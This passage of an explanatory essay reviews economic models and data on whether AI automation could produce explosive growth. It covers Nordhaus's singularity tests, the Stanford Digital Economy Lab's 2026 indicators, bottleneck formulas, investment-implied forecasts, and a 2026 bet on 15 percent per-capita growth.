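The tests look for gradual substitution, in which information capital replaces other inputs over decades before growth takes off. They could miss a change that begins only when machines cross some threshold of ability or cost. In Hanson's model, for example, growth and income shares are steady until investors start buying machine workers, so Nordhaus's tests would show nothing unusual before growth jumps.

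Nordhaus described such a threshold. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. He saw replacing human intelligence as different from earlier inventions such as steam and electricity, which multiplied what people could do. Yet his tests extend trends from a period when machines nearly always left at least one person doing the work.

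Paul Christiano gave the tests more credit in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*. He summarized their evidence as two findings: productivity was not accelerating, and the trends in capital implied that a singularity was at least a century away. He agreed that both counted against one arriving soon. Based only on economic arguments like these, he would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent, but he still saw a meaningful chance of an early one. He doubted some details of the model, such as its assumption that physical capital would keep growing slowly.

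Christiano expected a later date than Roodman's curve gives, for two reasons. Periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, and the world had already had about 40 years of relative stagnation, which he thought should delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years. Population growth may also have driven much of the past acceleration, and he did not expect it to do so again.

Hanson judged the model more harshly in his 2015 post *Failed Singularity Model*, noting that the data contradicted four of its six production-side predictions. He also thought the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. He did not take this as evidence against singularities in general, since many other models are possible. He praised the paper for setting a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

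### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats some of the tests every month. Its Transformation Tracker, described in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), follows 12 US indicators, including three from Nordhaus: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. The lab left out the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because they are hard to estimate regularly. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the direction of the effect is unclear. The ratio may rise at first if machines pile up before they can automate much work, but it should fall later as each machine produces more and more output.

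The lab fits a trend to each indicator, usually for 1997–2019, and simulates the values one would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It then compares these with an average of the latest year's data. A value between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and anything higher as strong evidence. Values at or below the 20th percentile count as contradictory evidence. The readings for 1 July 2026 were:

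| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
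| Strong (2) | Capital share; software and research capital's share of business assets |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral and three mild in May. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either month.

The two strong readings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the comparison assumes that trends stopped in 2010, so an indicator can reach the top category just by continuing to rise at its old pace. The lab describes both the capital share and the share of software and research as continuing their historical upward trends. Information equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since risen, but only back to its level in the early 2000s. Overall, the pattern is the one Nordhaus found in 2015, with rising shares for capital and information but no break in productivity growth.

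Some of the lab's additions test for routes to fast growth that Nordhaus's model leaves out. One of these, the supply-chain measure, is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, including at the suppliers and their suppliers. If that share reached 100 percent for electronics, machines could make more machines without human labour. It has been flat or slightly falling.

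The lab also expects interest rates to rise before an explosion, because capital becomes more productive and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Nordhaus expected rates to fall to zero. His equations support the lab's prediction, because an extra unit of capital produces cA units of output, and cA grows without limit.

Jobs data may offer an earlier sign of substitution. In a sample of 25,000 US firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Across all ages the gap was much smaller, with employment growing 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least. Researchers disagree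 about the cause, and one study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work instead.

### Growth implied by AI investment

Investment might give earlier warning than output, because companies must pay for machines before using them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent 155 billion dollars on capital projects in 2022 and 381 billion in 2025, and were on course to spend about 755 billion, or 2.4 percent of US GDP, in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

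In their model, a company's best stock of capital is proportional to its productivity, so a surge in investment indicates how large a productivity gain the company expects. They calculated that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment projected through 2027. They also allowed for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years. Depending on how many occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030.

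They inferred from stock prices that the chance of another such jump after 2030 was about 4 percent a year, and they expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year. The two numbers are consistent, since a 4 percent chance of a 170 percent increase averages 6.8 percent a year. But in this model most years have no jump, and the chance of going 25 years without one is about one in three. The 7 percent is an average over very different futures, and it is well below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent.

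The estimate also depends on the companies being right about future growth. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, and applying the same method then would have predicted a productivity boom in that sector, whether or not one followed. The method measures how much growth investors expect, and that has changed far more since 2015 than any measure in Nordhaus's tests.

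Wachter and Wachter also give a reason not to rely on interest rates as a warning. In their model, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when expected growth is 7 percent, because the future is so uncertain that people still want safe assets. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

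## What decides whether later models predict explosive growth?

Recent models of AI and growth produce very different results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that reaches a singularity within six years. In the slower of two simulations in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about whether some essential tasks still need people and whether automated research can more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

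### How AI could restart an old feedback loop

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) argues that for most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop ended around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI systems that could do people's work would restore the loop, because an economy could spend its output on building more of them and so accumulate labour as it accumulates machines.

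Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, turned this argument into a condition. Once AI does all the work, output is

Y = A × K^β

where K is capital, including AI workers. Technology, A, improves with research spending, but each advance makes the next one harder. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if β + r is greater than one.

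Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States. Suppose β is 0.75, which is below 1 because land and other fixed inputs also matter. Doubling both capital and research spending then multiplies output by 2^(0.75 + 0.32), or 2.10. Since output more than doubles, the economy can more than double its investment, and the next doubling takes less time. If β is only 0.6, output rises 1.89-fold and growth gradually slows. Hanson's learning-by-doing model has a similar threshold, but in that model technology improves through production instead of research.

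Erdil and Besiroglu also found that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any technological progress. They put the cost of an AI worker at about 15,000 dollars, based on rough estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of hardware. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output in such workers and other capital would grow about 30 percent a year. If each worker cost 150,000 dollars instead, their equations give growth of only about 6 percent.

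Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the probability at 30 percent, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving. They put their own odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. The experts in a survey that Davidson consulted were much more sceptical, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the organisers had given them no information about what advanced AI might do.

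### How much a few human tasks could slow growth

These equations assume that AI can do every task. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens if AI can never do all of them. In their model, output combines many tasks that are gross complements, so the scarcest tasks limit the total.

If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, their model approaches steady growth of 2 percent a year, even though machines end up doing almost all tasks. In their own example, capital's share of income levels off at about one-third. As in Baumol's argument, the few remaining human tasks stay expensive and account for most spending.

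Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the strength of this effect. Take a group of tasks that earns a share s of all income. If machines become infinitely productive at those tasks and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula follows from the constant-elasticity production function. Let ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one. Output to the power ρ is a sum of terms, one for each group of tasks, and each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of income. When the output of the automated group becomes infinite, its term falls to zero and only 1 − s of the sum remains. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the factor above.

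At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so unlimited output of tasks worth 30 percent of income raises total output by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30 percent | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 60 percent | 1.5 | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3 and put cognitive work at one-third of income. With those values, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than 20 percent.

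However, the formula assumes that all other workers and machines stay where they are. In the 30 percent example, the workers and machines that used to do the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If they were equally productive there, those tasks would have 1/0.7 times as many inputs, and output would rise 2.04-fold instead of 1.43-fold. A programmer can't become an electrician overnight, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow.

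Some of the evidence for a low elasticity of substitution comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet information technology's share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, as Nordhaus's singularity requires, its share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much past growth came from giving machines new tasks. If machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. This fits the idea of bottlenecks, because better machines would have achieved little while confined to the same tasks. But it also means that growth depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, which AI could speed up.

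In their simulations, growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. Growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last bottleneck tasks.

A weakness of Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates is that they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines were doing in each decade. They find that in private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

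### An explosion despite complementary tasks

Complementary tasks do not always prevent an explosion. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), every task produces data as a by-product. The data make machines better at the tasks they already do and let them take over new ones. If the stock of capital is fixed, the last human tasks disappear very slowly. If the economy can invest in more capital, growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are strong complements, and wages eventually stagnate.

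Nordhaus held that growth could explode only if capital and labour were gross substitutes. In this model they can be complements at any given level of automation, but a machine can completely replace a person within a single task, so capital gradually replaces labour across the economy as machines take over more tasks. An elasticity of substitution below one, measured while people still do many tasks, therefore can't rule out a later explosion. The result depends on machines eventually being able to do every task at some cost.

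Complementarity even helps automation spread. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy has to keep producing the ones for which machines have little data. Workers generate the missing data by doing those tasks, which helps machines replace them. When tasks are easy to substitute, investment can concentrate on a few tasks with plenty of data, and automation may stop partway.

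### Can automated research outrun harder ideas?

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research. Across the models they review, machines that can make more machines raise growth dramatically. Automating research speeds up this increase but may not produce it alone, because new ideas get harder to find. If r is 0.32, doubling research spending eventually improves technology by only 25 percent.

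Davidson and colleagues model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one can help the others. For example, better chips let programmers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Besides this technological feedback loop, the model has an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

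Their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, produces the six-year singularity when AI does all software research and other sectors are 5 percent automated. Bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if machines take over tasks fast enough.

A simpler model with one research sector shows how growth could change as automation advances. Suppose machines do a share a of the work in both production and research, and the elasticity between tasks is one. If fixed proportions of workers and machines do research, long-run growth in output per person is proportional to

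1 / (1 − (1 + r) × a)

With r at 0.32, growth explodes when a reaches 1/1.32, or 76 percent. Suppose machines now do one-third of the work and output per person grows 2 percent a year. Growth doubles to 4 percent when machines do 55 percent of the work, rises to about 15 percent when they do 70 percent, and exceeds 100 percent when they do 75 percent. These are long-run rates, which the economy would take time to reach, but they suggest that growth could look fairly ordinary until automation was well advanced.

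It is uncertain whether real feedback is strong enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. These estimates concern AI's abilities, which could accelerate without economic output doing so if bottlenecks remained elsewhere.

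### Forecasts for the next few years

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, compares three possible paths to 2030. The paths differ mainly in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it improves productivity.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Other results |
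|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | AI adds less than half a point to annual growth |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Close to what the median US adult expects in a survey of 10,980 people |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Growth reaches 15% a year; labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15 percent figure is not a forecast.

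Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce a singularity. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the one with the six-year singularity. The two results differ so much largely because the models include different feedback loops and cover different kinds of work.

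Anthropic's summary for general readers, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". The equations in the paper's model do not generate self-improvement, so it can only be a reason for assuming that AI advances quickly.

Moll and Imas, whose baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent, accept that a slightly modified textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they think double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together:

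- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The spending condition restates the bottleneck argument from the buyer's side, and it is probably the hardest to meet. The research condition is not strictly necessary. Growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario with almost no help from research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's economy of cheap AI workers grows twice as fast without any.

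Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about future income instead of growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, while 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten. They suspect few people would predict a tenfold rise if asked directly.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to bottlenecks. Those who expect faster growth usually reply that the bottlenecks won't last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecast is higher because the blogger expects automation to come sooner.

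In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research group Epoch AI added investor uncertainty and delays in moving workers between jobs to its growth model. The group concluded that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of scenarios than it had previously thought. It also warned that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks may be forcing the result they want.

This reply is strongest when it combines the bottleneck formula with the finding by Davidson and colleagues that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. At σ = 0.5, the gain is 2.5-fold when tasks worth 60 percent of income become unlimited, but 20-fold at 95 percent. Small gains from AI so far would therefore be consistent with very large gains later. But the formula gives no reason to expect the later tasks to be automated quickly, and Moll and Imas's doubts are mostly about timing.

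### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, Moll agreed to bet money on his view. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). His opponents win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a past peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

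The philosopher William MacAskill staked 10,000 dollars against Moll's 40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked 25,000 dollars on fast growth, against a total of 200,000 from Andrew Ho. All amounts rise with consumer prices. At four-to-one odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

The odds are only a rough guide to what each side believes. Moll should accept them if he puts the probability of fast growth anywhere below 20 percent, so they don't show how unlikely he thinks it is. Albanie and Cohen would receive their winnings in a much richer country, where an extra dollar might matter less to them, so they may need a probability well above 20 percent to find the bet worthwhile. If MacAskill wins, Moll will instead direct the 40,000 dollars to a charity that works on AI safety or existential risk.

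The threshold is also higher than the growth rate that Moll and Imas call extremely unlikely. If output per person grew 12 percent a year, their essay would be wrong but Moll would win the bet. He could even win if GDP growth peaked at 15 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, because population growth would keep growth in output per person slightly below the threshold.
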